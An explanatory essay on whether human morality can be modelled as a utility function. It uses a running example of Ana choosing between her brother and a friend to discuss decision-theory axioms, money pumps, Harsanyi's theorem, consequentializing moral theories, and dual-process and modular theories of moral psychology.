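# Does human morality resemble a utility function? Conflicting values, changing values and moral debate

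## What a utility function is and what it would mean for morality to have one

A utility function is a rule that gives every option a number, with higher numbers for more preferred options. Economists use utility functions to model how people spend and gamble, and decision theorists use them to say what makes a set of preferences rational. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether human morality resembles one. The doubt arises from ordinary situations. Ana's brother has just come home from hospital and needs someone with him on the same day that she has promised to help her oldest friend move house. She feels that she owes the day to each of them.

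Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, mention this same conflict, in which a friend and a sibling need help at the same time. They think separate mental systems may represent the situation, each producing its own intuition about the right thing to do. Ana can spend the whole day with her brother, the whole day with her friend, or half a day with each. If her morality resembles a utility function, it places all three options on one scale, however torn she feels.

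### From preferences to numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats preference as a comparative attitude, in which a person who prefers one option to another considers it more desirable or more choice-worthy. Many economists use the word simply to mean whatever a person chooses or would choose. Ana will do something today, so she automatically has a preference in the economists' sense, even if she ends the day with no idea which option was right. Moral judgment fits the first sense better, because people can judge an act right and fail to do it.

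Preferences are complete if, for any two options, one is better or both are equally good. This is easy to accept when the options are similar, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of two investment portfolios. It is much less obvious in the encyclopedia's other example, which compares two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Some philosophers hold that moral options can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

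Preferences are transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. A person with several moral concerns can easily violate this condition. Suppose Ana has three: doing the most good, keeping her promise, and treating the two people evenly. Half a day of her time would not help either of them much, and she spent last weekend with her friend, so the three concerns rank her options differently.

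| Concern | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the most good | Brother | Friend | Split day |
| Keeping her promise | Friend | Split day | Brother |
| Treating both evenly | Split day | Brother | Friend |

If Ana compares the options in pairs and each time picks the one most of her concerns favor, she ranks her brother above her friend, her friend above the split day, and the split day above her brother. No assignment of one number to each option can reproduce that ranking. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, describe the same pattern in someone choosing between Princeton, Stanford and Yale, and they doubt that such a person deserves to be called irrational. The philosopher Larry Temkin has also argued that preferences may run in circles when different features stand out in different comparisons. John Broome, by contrast,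 takes transitivity to be part of what "better" means. If the split day really is different when the alternative is her brother, he would have Ana describe it as a separate option, which removes the circle.

If preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, we can represent them with numbers without assuming anything else. We can rank the options from worst to best, with ties where two are equally good, then assign 1 to the lowest rank, 2 to the next, and so on. No set of numbers can represent incomplete or intransitive preferences, because any two numbers can be compared and their order is always transitive.

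Suppose Ana settles on a ranking with her friend lowest, the split day next and her brother highest. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent that ranking, and 1, 2 and 900 represent it equally well. Decision theorists call such numbers ordinal because they show only order. Averaging them makes no sense, because the result depends on which set is used. An even chance of the lowest and highest options averages 2 on the first set, the same as the split day, but 450.5 on the second, where the split day is still 2.

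### Adding lotteries

Utility numbers can convey more information when risk is included. Frank Ramsey suggested this in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked it out in 1944. They added lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities, and set four conditions, or axioms, for a person's preferences among them.

The first two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to lotteries as well as sure outcomes. The third is continuity. If one option lies between a worse one and a better one, some lottery between the worse and the better is exactly as good as the middle option. The fourth is independence. If A is at least as good as B, then a lottery between A and C is at least as good as a lottery between B and C with the same chance of C.

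Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the person does. The expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the relative sizes of the gaps between options are now meaningful.

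Suppose that Ana is at her friend's house, her brother lives across town, and the bus drivers may strike. If she waits for the bus and it runs, she spends the whole day with her brother. If it doesn't run, she spends the whole day with her friend. A neighbour offers to drive her across at noon, which would guarantee a day split between the two. Ana finds waiting and accepting the lift equally right when the bus has a 70 percent chance of running. If we give the day with her friend a utility of 0 and the day with her brother a utility of 1, waiting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Since the split day is equally right, its utility is also 0.7, seven tenths of the way from her worst option to her best.

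If the chance of a bus drops to 60 percent, waiting is worth 0.6, less than the split day's 0.7, so the lift becomes the better choice. It is still the better choice on a scale from 20 to 30, where the split day is worth 27 and waiting is worth 26.

Both axioms about risk raise moral problems. Suppose Ana holds that she must never endanger her brother's life for any lesser good. Continuity implies that she would accept some small enough chance of his death in return for a slightly better day. People often recoil from this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars would still cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Absolute prohibitions face a similar difficulty. Many acts carry a tiny chance of killing an innocent person, so a rule that put avoiding that chance before everything else would leave little room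 for any other concern. Preferences can still be represented with numbers without continuity. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a 1952 result by Melvin Hausner in which a list of numbers replaces the single utility number, and a later number matters only when the earlier ones tie.

Independence conflicts with a common idea of fairness. If Ana's brother and friend had exactly equal claims on her, independence would make tossing a coin between them as right as picking one, but plenty of people would think the toss fairer. The LessWrong essay gives the example of a parent with two children and one car to give, and considers the natural fix, which is to count "her friend got the day after a fair draw" as a different outcome from "her friend got the day". But the theorem's proof assumes that the person does not care where the chances come from, so this fix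 weakens the case for applying the theorem. Also, if outcomes can be redescribed freely in this way, any behaviour fits some utility function.

People break independence over money too. In Kloumann and Tygert's version of a problem from the French economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a guaranteed $1 billion to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 billion, a 10 percent chance of $2 billion and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people also prefer a 10 percent chance of $2 billion to an 11 percent chance of $1 billion. If v0, v1 and v2 are the utilities of nothing, $1 billion and $2 billion, the first preference implies that 0.11 v1 is greater than 0.10 v2 + 0.01 v0, and the second implies that it is smaller.

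Allais's problem counts against expected utility as an account of how people rank gambles, but someone who answers it in the usual way may still rank every sure outcome consistently. Ana's ordering of her three possible days, for example, needs neither continuity nor independence. Kloumann and Tygert therefore go too far when they infer that the theorem should have little bearing on ethics because real people may not obey its assumptions.

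### Moral rankings, wants and utilitarianism

Ana may be certain that her brother should come first and still want to spend the day with her friend, who is better company. Her moral ranking orders her options by how right she judges them, and a second ranking orders the same options by how much she wants them. Either ranking could be complete and transitive even if the other is not.

Guzmán and colleagues also treat a moral judgment as one of several inputs to a decision. They imagine a fisherman with a sick brother and a poor catch who wonders how many of his neighbour's fish to steal. Taking three may feel most right to him, but he would enjoy the extra food if he took more, and he fears what his neighbour might do if she found out. How Ana spends her Saturdays is therefore a poor guide to her moral ranking, so researchers have to ask her what she judges right and rely on her answer.

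A person can have a utility function without being a utilitarian. Utilitarianism is one theory of what the moral ranking should be. It holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, with everyone's welfare counting equally. A utilitarian Ana would estimate how much good her day would do each of the two, and her family tie would matter only through its effects. Another Ana might give her brother extra weight simply because he is her brother, and she could have a utility function too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the description of an outcome can include what the person did to bring it about, so "Ana broke her promise" can lower an option's number even if nobody is worse off.

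Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers also don't measure welfare. Ana and her friend could both put the split day at 0.7 without gaining equally from it. One of them might see the three options as ranging from dreadful to wonderful and the other as ranging from bad to fairly bad, yet their numbers would be identical. A utilitarian who wants to add up benefits across people therefore needs another way to measure them. *VNM expected utility theory* adds that a person cannot sacrifice utility of this kind for others. Ana can give up her comfort for her brother, but if she prefers on the whole to do so, that option already has the highest number.

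### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Morality resembles a utility function" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that some utility function describes a person's moral judgments. Researchers can check this by fitting a function to some of the judgments and seeing how well it predicts the rest. In 21 scenarios with different numbers, Guzmán and colleagues asked 1,745 people how many civilians a country should sacrifice in bombing raids to end a war sooner and save soldiers. They then fitted a function with a weight for each group. A weight is how much one value counts against another when the two conflict. On a scale from 0 to 1, civilians' lives had a weight of 0.61 when neither group was willing to take part in the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. These figures come from average answers, so they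 describe a typical respondent and may not fit any actual person.

A stronger claim is that a person's judgments pass consistency tests that they could have failed. The usual test is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, which checks whether a series of choices could come from maximizing one utility function. Ana would fail if she judged the split day more right than the whole day with her brother, but her answers about other Saturdays, when the needs were the same and only her spare hours differed, implied the opposite. In the version of the war dilemma where both groups were unwilling, 71 percent of Guzmán and colleagues' subjects never contradicted themselves in this way, while simulated subjects answering at random had a median of 61 violations. Every outcome in the dilemma was certain, so the experiment tested how subjects ordered the options but not whether their judgments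 satisfied continuity and independence.

Someone could pass every such test without having a utility function in her head. The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* says that rational people act as if they maximized expected utility, but need not do so explicitly. The third claim is that the mind really does the computation. Guzmán and colleagues propose that the mind builds a temporary utility function for each dilemma, a "rightness function", outside awareness, and lets it fade once the judgment is made. Consistent answers alone are weak evidence for this, because different mental processes can produce the same answers. The pattern of errors is better evidence. If people stayed consistent by checking each new answer against their earlier ones, they should slip more often as consistency became harder to maintain, but among subjects who chose compromises the median number of violations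 stayed near zero throughout. Even if the proposal is correct, it does not follow that Ana has one lasting scale for all her values, because she might build one function this Saturday and a different one the next.

The last claim is that a person would have a utility function, or ought to have one, after thinking her values through. Researchers could test the prediction that she would have one by showing people their own contradictions and watching whether they revise their judgments into a single ranking, but the claim that she ought to have one needs an argument. The two are easy to confuse because neoclassical economists use expected utility theory to prescribe choices as well as to explain and predict them, according to Stefánsson in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. Kloumann and Tygert stress that real people violate the axioms. This is a problem for the claim about consistency,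 but it does not settle what people ought to do.

The best-known argument that preferences ought not to run in a circle is the money pump. Suppose the Ana with circular preferences has arranged to spend the day with her friend. She prefers seeing her brother to seeing her friend, so she switches. She prefers the split day to seeing her brother, so she switches again. She prefers seeing her friend to the split day, so she pays a little to switch back, and ends up with her original plan and less money. The argument works only against someone who acts on her rankings, and Ana could hold circular moral judgments for years without making those trades. But a moral ranking she could not safely act on would be of limited use to her.

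The money pump is an argument against circular preferences, not incomplete ones. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires a view on every pair of options. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists ask only that preferences be coherently extendible, which means that the person could fill in the missing comparisons without breaking transitivity or any other requirement of rationality. Suppose Ana is sure that both her brother and the split day are better than her friend, but has no view on which of those two is better. She meets this standard because she could complete her ranking by putting either one first or by ranking them equally. If her preferences were circular, she would fail it, because adding comparisons cannot remove a loop. By this standard, a reasonable person need not already have a utility function, as long as she could come to have one. Her present judgments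 may leave open which one it would be.

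## The view that weighing conflicting values already amounts to a utility function

People who think morality resembles a utility function usually start by noting that a person can feel badly torn between two options and still rank one above the other. They accept that Ana has several values and that nothing she does on Saturday will satisfy all of them. But she has to weigh those values against each other to decide what is right, and they think this weighing already gives her a single ranking.

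### Scoring each option on each value

Decision analysts have a standard method for this kind of weighing, called multi-attribute utility, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 book. The analyst scores every option on every value, multiplies each score by that value's weight, and adds up the results for each option. Suppose Ana cares about looking after her brother and keeping her promise. Splitting the day would do little for her brother or the person she made the promise to, so she scores that option 40 out of 100 on both values.

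| Option | Brother's care (weight 0.55) | Promise (weight 0.45) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brother | 100 | 0 | 55 |
| Friend | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Split day | 40 | 40 | 40 |

She will put her brother first and feel terrible, because she gives up all 45 points that her promise was worth. Another choice with the same ten-point margin might not trouble her. If one route to her brother's house gave her more time with him and was no worse in any other way, she would take it without hesitation. How torn she feels depends on how much she loses by taking the best option, while her ranking depends only on the gap between the totals, so feeling torn is poor evidence that she has no ranking.

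The weight of 0.55 reflects how much Ana values giving her brother a full day's help instead of none, relative to keeping her promise instead of breaking it. It doesn't mean that brothers matter more than promises in general. If he only needed someone to fetch his shopping, a day of her time would do him less good and the weight should fall. Ana can find her weights by imagining a day on which she helps nobody, then asking which of these two improvements she would make first and how much less the other is worth to her.

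Adding up scores works only if Ana trades one value against another at the same rate whatever happens to her other values. Suppose she would put her brother before her promise if her friendship was healthy, but keep the promise if the friendship was close to breaking. No fixed weight for promises can represent both judgments. She could still have a utility function, but it would need a more complicated formula. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, similarly warns against assuming that the goodness of a whole is the sum of the goodness of its parts. Two things might each be better than a third on their own, but worse than it together.

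### Harsanyi's theorem

Under some conditions, however, only a weighted sum works. The economist John Harsanyi found these conditions while studying how to judge the welfare of a society. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) explains that his fellow economist Abram Bergson had recommended letting a social welfare function take whatever mathematical form suited a person's ethical judgments. Harsanyi's theorem allows much less choice of form. It concerns a society of individuals, but we can also apply it to one person with several modules, which are mental systems that each produce their own kind of moral judgment from their own inputs.

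Suppose each module's rankings of lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, so that each module has a utility function of its own: u1, u2 and so on. Suppose the whole person's rankings satisfy the axioms too. Finally, suppose the person is indifferent between two options whenever all of the modules rank them equally. Then the person's utility function must be

U = w1u1 + w2u2 + … + wnun + a constant,

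where each w is a fixed weight.

Ana is indifferent between two options whenever each of her modules scores them equally, so her utility for an option can depend only on its module scores. Every module scores a fair coin toss between two options halfway between its scores for the two. Ana must also value the toss halfway between them, because she satisfies the axioms herself. The same holds for any other odds. Her utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the module scores, plus a constant.

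Suppose one of Ana's modules responds only to her brother's needs and another only to her promises. A lottery gives her a 40 percent chance of a day with her brother, a 40 percent chance of a day with her friend, and a 20 percent chance of getting stuck in traffic and helping nobody. The lottery scores 40 with both modules, the same as the split day, so Ana has to be indifferent between them. If the day with her brother is worth 55 to her, the day with her friend 45 and helping nobody 0, the lottery is worth 0.4 × 55 + 0.4 × 45 = 40. The split day must also be worth 40, which is its total in the table.

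Ana might object that the split day is better because both people definitely get some help. This preference is consistent with the theorem if she has a third module, for equal treatment, that scores the split day higher than a day spent with only one of them. But if she values the fairness of the draw itself, she violates the independence axiom, and the theorem no longer applies to her.

The indifference condition also allows negative weights, so Ana could count her brother's care against an option. To rule this out, we must add that she prefers one option to another whenever at least one module rates it higher and none rates it lower. The modules must also provide more than a ranking of the options. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that rankings alone are much harder to combine.

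A bigger limitation is that Harsanyi assumed the whole person to be consistent. His theorem describes the utility function of someone who already has one, so it gives no reason to expect that a person with conflicting modules will end up with a consistent ranking. In the earlier example, Ana's three concerns gave her circular preferences.

### Paying to go in a circle

Money pumps are meant to show why she should avoid circular preferences. In the simple one described earlier, she switches from her friend to her brother, then to the split day, and then pays to switch back to her friend.

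If she knew all the offers in advance, she could avoid this by reasoning backwards. She would see that once she had the split day, she would pay to return to her friend, so switching from her brother to the split day would leave her with her friend and less money. She likes that less than seeing her brother, so she would make the first switch and then stop.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, closes this escape by putting the payment first. Suppose Ana has the same circular ranking, with her brother above her friend, her friend above the split day, and the split day above her brother, but this time she starts with a plan to see her brother. A cousin who is organizing the family's weekend tells her that he will make up to three offers:

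1. She can pay $5 to fix the day with her brother, and the offers end there.
2. If she refuses, she can spend the day with her friend instead.
3. If she refuses again, she can split the day. If she turns this down too, she sees her brother and pays nothing.

Ana knows that she would accept the third offer, because she prefers the split day to seeing her brother. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to the split day, and she prefers seeing her friend to that, so she would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would then lead to a day with her friend. If she would pay $5 to see her brother instead of her friend, she accepts the first offer and pays for a plan that she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

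Ana could just say no three times. Philosophers call this resolute choice, which means that she makes a plan and sticks to it, even when she would prefer something else if she hadn't made the plan. Gustafsson rules it out at first by assuming that only the options still open to Ana should affect her choice. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this assumption is very restrictive because it prevents people from using what they remember of their earlier plans.

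Gustafsson later argues against resolute choice. If Ana refuses the split day while still preferring it, all things considered, she acts against her own preference, which he thinks is irrational. If making the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer wants the split day, she escapes only by giving up the circular ranking, which suggests something was wrong with it. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, is less sure what the pumps prove. He builds one that works even on someone who foresees it, but it requires an exploiter who keeps returning with new offers, and he questions whether being exploitable has to be a sign of irrationality.

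Like the simple pump, Gustafsson's version works only against someone who acts on her ranking. It may give Ana a reason to drop a circular moral ranking, but it doesn't show that she never had one, and the view that weighing *already* amounts to a utility function requires this.

### Putting morality into the equation

Economists have a more direct way of bringing morality into utility. For years their models of generosity assumed that people care about how much money they and others get. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews experiments that such models can't explain. In one, John List gave people $10 and let them pass up to $5 of it to a stranger who had $5. About 70 percent gave something, most often $2.50. List then gave another group the extra option of taking $1 from the stranger. Only 20 percent took it, but the most common choice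 was now to give nothing. If people cared only about the final amounts, adding an option that most of them didn't want should not have put them off giving $2.50.

Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, propose a utility function with a moral term:

u(a) = v(π(a)) + μP(a).

Here π(a) is the money a person gets from action a, and v is the value they place on that money. P(a) is how right they personally think the action is, and μ is how much they care about doing what they think is right.

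Suppose someone has $10 and can keep it or share it equally. She values each dollar at 1, and μ is how much weight she gives to doing what is right. If she rates sharing at 1 for rightness and keeping at 0, keeping is worth 10 and sharing is worth 5 + μ, so she shares if μ is more than 5. Now suppose she can also take money from the other person. Keeping the $10 may look less bad next to stealing, and its rating might rise to 0.5. If μ is 7, sharing is worth 12 in both cases, but the value of keeping rises from 10 to 13.5. She shares in the first case and keeps the money in the second, even though she cares about morality just as much.

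Earlier economists used the same two-part form with other kinds of norms. Levitt and List added a moral cost that depends partly on whether anyone is watching. Krupka and Weber used ratings of how socially appropriate an action is, and found that people do think keeping the money is much less inappropriate when taking is possible. Capraro and Perc prefer personal norms because they explain behavior in more games. In an experiment by Schram and Charness, advice about what other people approve of made subjects more generous only when their choices were public. By contrast, asking people what they personally thought was morally right raised donations to real charities by 44 percent.

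To estimate the function, researchers ask subjects how right each action is, then use the ratings and the payoffs to predict what the subjects do. This gives an average μ for the group. The results are good evidence that people trade doing right against money, but we learn less from them about morality itself, because the formula takes P as given. Ana's rating for a day with her brother would already reflect his needs, her promise and everything else she thinks relevant. Capraro and Perc don't model how people arrive at such ratings, and they regard their formula as a first attempt.

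Some people go further and draw no line between moral values and other preferences. In their view, someone who agonizes between a selfish act and a right one simply wants both about equally. Most moral choices go unnoticed because they are easy, and behaving badly often takes more effort than behaving well. Most people would have to talk themselves into cruelty, which would come naturally if morality were a struggle of willpower against desire. It also doesn't matter, on this view, whether moral and selfish values depend on different parts of the brain. Sights and sounds also depend on different parts, and nobody thinks a person needs a separate utility function for each. Someone with two separate functions couldn't rank her options until she combined them.

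Temptation is harder to fit into this view. A man might download music illegally about half the time and feel guilty, and pay for it the other half and resent it. Choosing which of two friends to invite on a trip could be just as difficult for him, but it wouldn't feel like resisting anything. A defender of the view can reply that some values are harder to combine than others, and that people call the effort of combining them "willpower". But if the man often acts before he has finished combining his values, it is unclear which ranking of the two options is his.

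Neither morality nor pleasure always takes priority in people's choices. Defenders also infer from this that people add their values together, but that doesn't follow, because someone who obeyed her conscience on weekdays and her appetites at weekends would show the same pattern without adding anything.

### When a utility function is too easy to find

It is easy to prove that Ana has a utility function if any function counts. If we assign 1 to whatever she does at each moment and 0 to everything else, she maximizes that function perfectly, just as a stone maximizes a function that assigns 1 to staying put. But we can't use such a function to predict what she will do next. Less extreme functions can have the same fault. For example, a function with twenty adjustable numbers, one for each of twenty judgments, can fit them all without helping us predict the twenty-first.

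Some defenders readily accept this, saying that a utility function is only a model of behavior and that adding parameters will make it fit as closely as anyone likes. No counterexample can then count against the view, because it no longer excludes anything. To say something about morality, defenders have to limit the number of adjustable weights and test the function on judgments it wasn't fitted to. Capraro and Perc's function does better in this respect than one that can fit anything, because they measure P by asking people instead of picking whatever value matches people's behavior.

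Defenders also have to decide in advance which outcomes count as different. Capraro, Halpern and Perc describe a game in which people choose between an equal division of money and an unequal one with a larger total. Subjects choose the equal division more often when it is labeled "more fair", and the larger total more often when it is labeled "more generous". A utility function can represent these choices if the label is part of the outcome. But if every new wording creates a new outcome, nobody's choices can be inconsistent, because nobody faces the same option twice.

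Gustafsson needs to block this move as well, since Ana could otherwise escape his money pump by saying that "my brother, after I refused to pay" is a different outcome from "my brother". His rule is that two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them, and he thinks it would be irrational for Ana to care about the difference here. The rule is less helpful for moral outcomes, because people with different moral views disagree about whether it is rational to care that her friend lost a fair draw and was not simply passed over.

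### Recasting moral theories as rankings

Philosophers have had a similar argument about whole moral theories. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if its outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative, and utilitarianism is the best-known example. To "consequentialize" a rival theory is to recast it in this form. Brown quotes the philosopher James Dreier's method, which is to build whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If it forbids breaking them absolutely, the consequentialist version gives a broken promise a negative weight that takes priority over everything else.

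Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that any plausible non-consequentialist theory can go through this procedure without changing its verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have mostly done this hoping to keep consequentialism while avoiding utilitarianism's counterintuitive implications. The forum post *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* uses a similar result to argue for consequentialism. It argues that consequentialists can account for rights and duties, but that a theory based on rights cannot account for the fundamental importance of consequences. This argument is weak because, if nearly every moral theory fits the form, fitting it is no reason to believe a theory.

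Matching a person's moral verdicts also doesn't establish their reasons. Someone who refuses to lie out of respect for others could agree about every act with someone who refuses because they rank outcomes that include lies last. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, thinks the more important question is whether we should consequentialize a theory, assuming that we can. Paul Hurley denies that we always can, and argues that even standard Kantian and Aristotelian theories resist consequentializing.

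Brown gives the most precise account of what the form excludes. He treats a moral theory as a rule that takes the options open to a person and picks out the right ones. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of outcomes such that the right options are always those at the top. He then proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality:** two people with the same options have the same right options.
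- **No moral dilemmas:** at least one option is always right.
- **Dominance:** if one option is right and another is wrong when both are available, the wrong one never becomes right while the other is still available.

Many familiar moral views violate agent neutrality. Suppose that either Ana or a stranger will violate someone's rights, and that each can determine which of them does it. A theory that forbids people to violate rights themselves requires Ana to make it the stranger and the stranger to make it Ana, so no single ranking fits both requirements. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, considers the contrast between agent-neutral and agent-centered theories more important than that between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View*, disputes Brown's conclusion and argues that consequentialism with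 agent-neutral value is compatible with such rules.

This dispute matters little to whether one person's morality resembles a utility function. Ana can rank her brother's needs above a stranger's, the stranger can do the reverse, and each can have a utility function. Brown's proof uses agent neutrality only to give everyone the same ranking. For Ana alone, the other two conditions guarantee a complete and transitive ranking with the right options at the top.

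Reasonable people can violate dominance. Suppose Ana thinks an act is right if it produces at least 80 percent as much well-being as the best alternative. If her options are worth 120, 100 and 80, the cutoff is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. If the option worth 120 is replaced with one worth 60, the cutoff drops to 80, and the options worth 100 and 80 are both right. Ana still has a utility function in the sense that she ranks every option by well-being, but an act can be right without being at the top of her ranking.

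Another of Brown's examples comes from the philosopher Ted Sider, who proposed that an act is right if it maximizes either everyone's well-being or the well-being of everyone except the person acting. Say Ana has two cinema tickets, and she and her neighbor would enjoy the film equally. It is right for them both to go, or for her to give him a ticket and stay at home, but wrong for her to go alone and throw the other ticket away. If she has only one ticket, she may either keep it or give it to him. So going alone is wrong in the first case and right in the second, even though she could send only her neighbor in both cases, and doing so would be right each time.

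These verdicts seem sensible. Ana could restore a single ranking by distinguishing "I went and wasted a ticket" from "I went with the only ticket", a difference people do care about. In general, she could let the value of an outcome depend on what else was available. Brown objects that many different rankings would then fit the same verdicts. A more familiar problem for the utility view is that if outcomes can change with every set of options, Ana will satisfy dominance whatever she thinks.

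The condition about moral dilemmas bears most directly on what Ana feels on Saturday. Any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list of options has at least one at the top, so if the top options are the right ones, she can always act rightly. Someone who believes in absolute rights must deny this if every option in some situations violates such a right. Brown finds moral dilemmas implausible and counts their exclusion in consequentialism's favor. A defender of the utility view can say that Ana is right to visit her brother and that her feeling is regret about the 45 points she gave up. But Ana may think she owes her friend an apology, and people don't usually apologize for doing the right thing.

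## The view that morality is several systems with no shared ranking

If Ana did the right thing by visiting her brother, it is odd that she feels she owes her friend an apology. One explanation is that she has several systems for making moral judgments. One system responds to people's needs and favored her brother. Another responds to promises and favored her friend, and it kept producing guilt after she had decided. On this view, each system may have its own ranking, but Ana has no ranking that covers them all.

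This view makes two claims, that moral judgment draws on more than one system and that the systems' results never end up on a common scale. Psychologists have plenty of evidence for the first claim but much less for the second, which doesn't follow from the first.

### What counts as a module

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the strict definition of a module in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A module deals with one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and above all is encapsulated, meaning it can't use most of what the person knows. For example, two equal lines look unequal if one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails, even to someone who has just measured them. Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but that reasoning wasn't, because anything a person knows might bear on what she should believe.

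Most moral judgments aren't encapsulated. If Ana learns that her friend has hired movers, her sense of obligation to help with the move will shrink within seconds. Some disgust reactions come closer to Fodor's definition, since people can be sure that an act harmed nobody and still feel that it was wrong.

Evolutionary psychologists use "module" more loosely, to mean a system that specializes in one job, as the heart specializes in pumping blood. Such a system may be slow or open to new information. Modules in this sense are easier to find, but saying that morality has them is less informative. *Greene's dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind* (2026) argues that the dispute over modularity isn't purely empirical, because the two sides have different standards for a good explanation in cognitive science.

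The looser sense is enough for the question about utility functions, which depends on whether different systems rank the same options differently. Slow or learned systems can do that as easily as fast or innate ones. Encapsulation would mainly affect how long a conflict lasts. Ana couldn't use reasoning to change the output of an encapsulated system, so she might go on feeling guilty about breaking a promise even if she had good grounds to break it.

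### Greene's two processes

Joshua Greene's dual-process theory has only two systems. He developed it from cases in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. Most people think it is acceptable to turn a switch that diverts the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead. They think it is wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this would also kill one person to save five. Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. An automatic emotional response makes pushing feel wrong, while reasoning about costs and benefits favors saving the five. Using brain scans, Greene and his colleagues linked the emotional response to brain areas involved in emotion and the reasoning to areas involved in cognitive control.

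They also reported that people took longer to approve of pushing, as if they first had to override a feeling. McGuire and colleagues reanalyzed those reaction times, and Greene (2009) accepted that their reanalysis overturned his interpretation. He kept the theory because he thought later experiments supported it. In one, giving people a second task at the same time slowed their cost-benefit judgments but not their other judgments.

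By 2023 Greene had given up the claim about speed altogether. The psychologist Wim De Neys had argued that both responses to such dilemmas are intuitive, and several experiments had found that cost-benefit judgments are no slower. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene (2023) agrees that neither response starts before the other, but he still thinks they come from different systems.

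His main evidence is from patients with brain damage. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who have weak emotional responses, are far more likely than others to approve of sacrificing one person to save five. People with damage to the hippocampus or to the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in goal-directed decisions, are far more likely to reject it. These opposite effects would be hard to explain if a single system produced both judgments. The hippocampal result is less secure than the others, since Craver and colleagues reported evidence against it.

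Greene now describes the difference in terms that Fiery Cushman borrowed from research on learning. A person can predict an action's results and value those, or she can attach a value to the action itself based on how similar actions turned out before. Someone who has learned from childhood that shoving people leads to tears and punishment may feel that shoving is bad even when it would save lives.

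This is good evidence for at least two systems. But Greene thinks that both responses come to mind quickly and that further processing then decides between them. That processing might use a shared ranking, and we can't tell from the patients' judgments whether it does.

### Foundations, rulebooks and kinds of cooperation

Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and their colleagues think two systems are too few. Their moral foundations theory began with five sets of concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They propose that everyone is born with an early version of each, shaped by evolution, which culture then revises. They also propose that each set produces quick intuitions that people justify afterwards. A child who sees a dog being kicked reacts out of care, and a soldier who sees his country's flag in a trash can reacts out of loyalty.

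Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires. In a 2009 study, Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek found that American liberals rated care and fairness much more relevant to morality than the other three concerns, while conservatives rated all five more equally. People's answers to questions about the same foundation also tend to correlate. Separate systems would produce this pattern, but it could also arise because people learn certain values together, in church or from their parents. The number of foundations isn't settled either. In 2023 the theory's proponents split fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that people should get what they deserve.

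Graham and his colleagues also asked people how much money they would need to do things like kicking a dog in the head. Many named a price for violating several foundations, which puts those foundations on a common dollar scale. Others said that no amount would be enough. The foundations don't determine which kind of answer a person gives.

Leda Cosmides and her colleagues start from the problems that human ancestors had to solve, such as living with relatives, trading favors and fighting alongside allies. Each problem rewards different behavior, so they expect the mind to have a different set of rules for each. A brother may be entitled to help because he needs it, whatever he did last year. A trading partner who took help last year and gave nothing back has a much weaker claim, and an ally who stays home during a fight may deserve punishment.

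Cosmides's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards. Each card has information on both sides, and subjects must turn over only the cards that could reveal a violation of a rule. With an abstract rule about letters and numbers, usually fewer than a quarter of people choose correctly. Many more succeed when each card describes a person and the rule is something like "If you borrow the car, you must fill the tank". They check the person who borrowed the car and the person who left the tank empty, because either might have cheated. Cosmides infers that people have a system for detecting cheats. Critics reply that such stories only make it clearer which cards are relevant.

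In 2007 Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides reported that two cues predicted both how much people helped a sibling and how strongly they objected to incest. The cues were whether people had seen their mother care for the sibling as a newborn and how many years they had lived with the sibling. A system that estimates who is family would explain why helping and objecting to incest go together, whereas a general concern for welfare would not.

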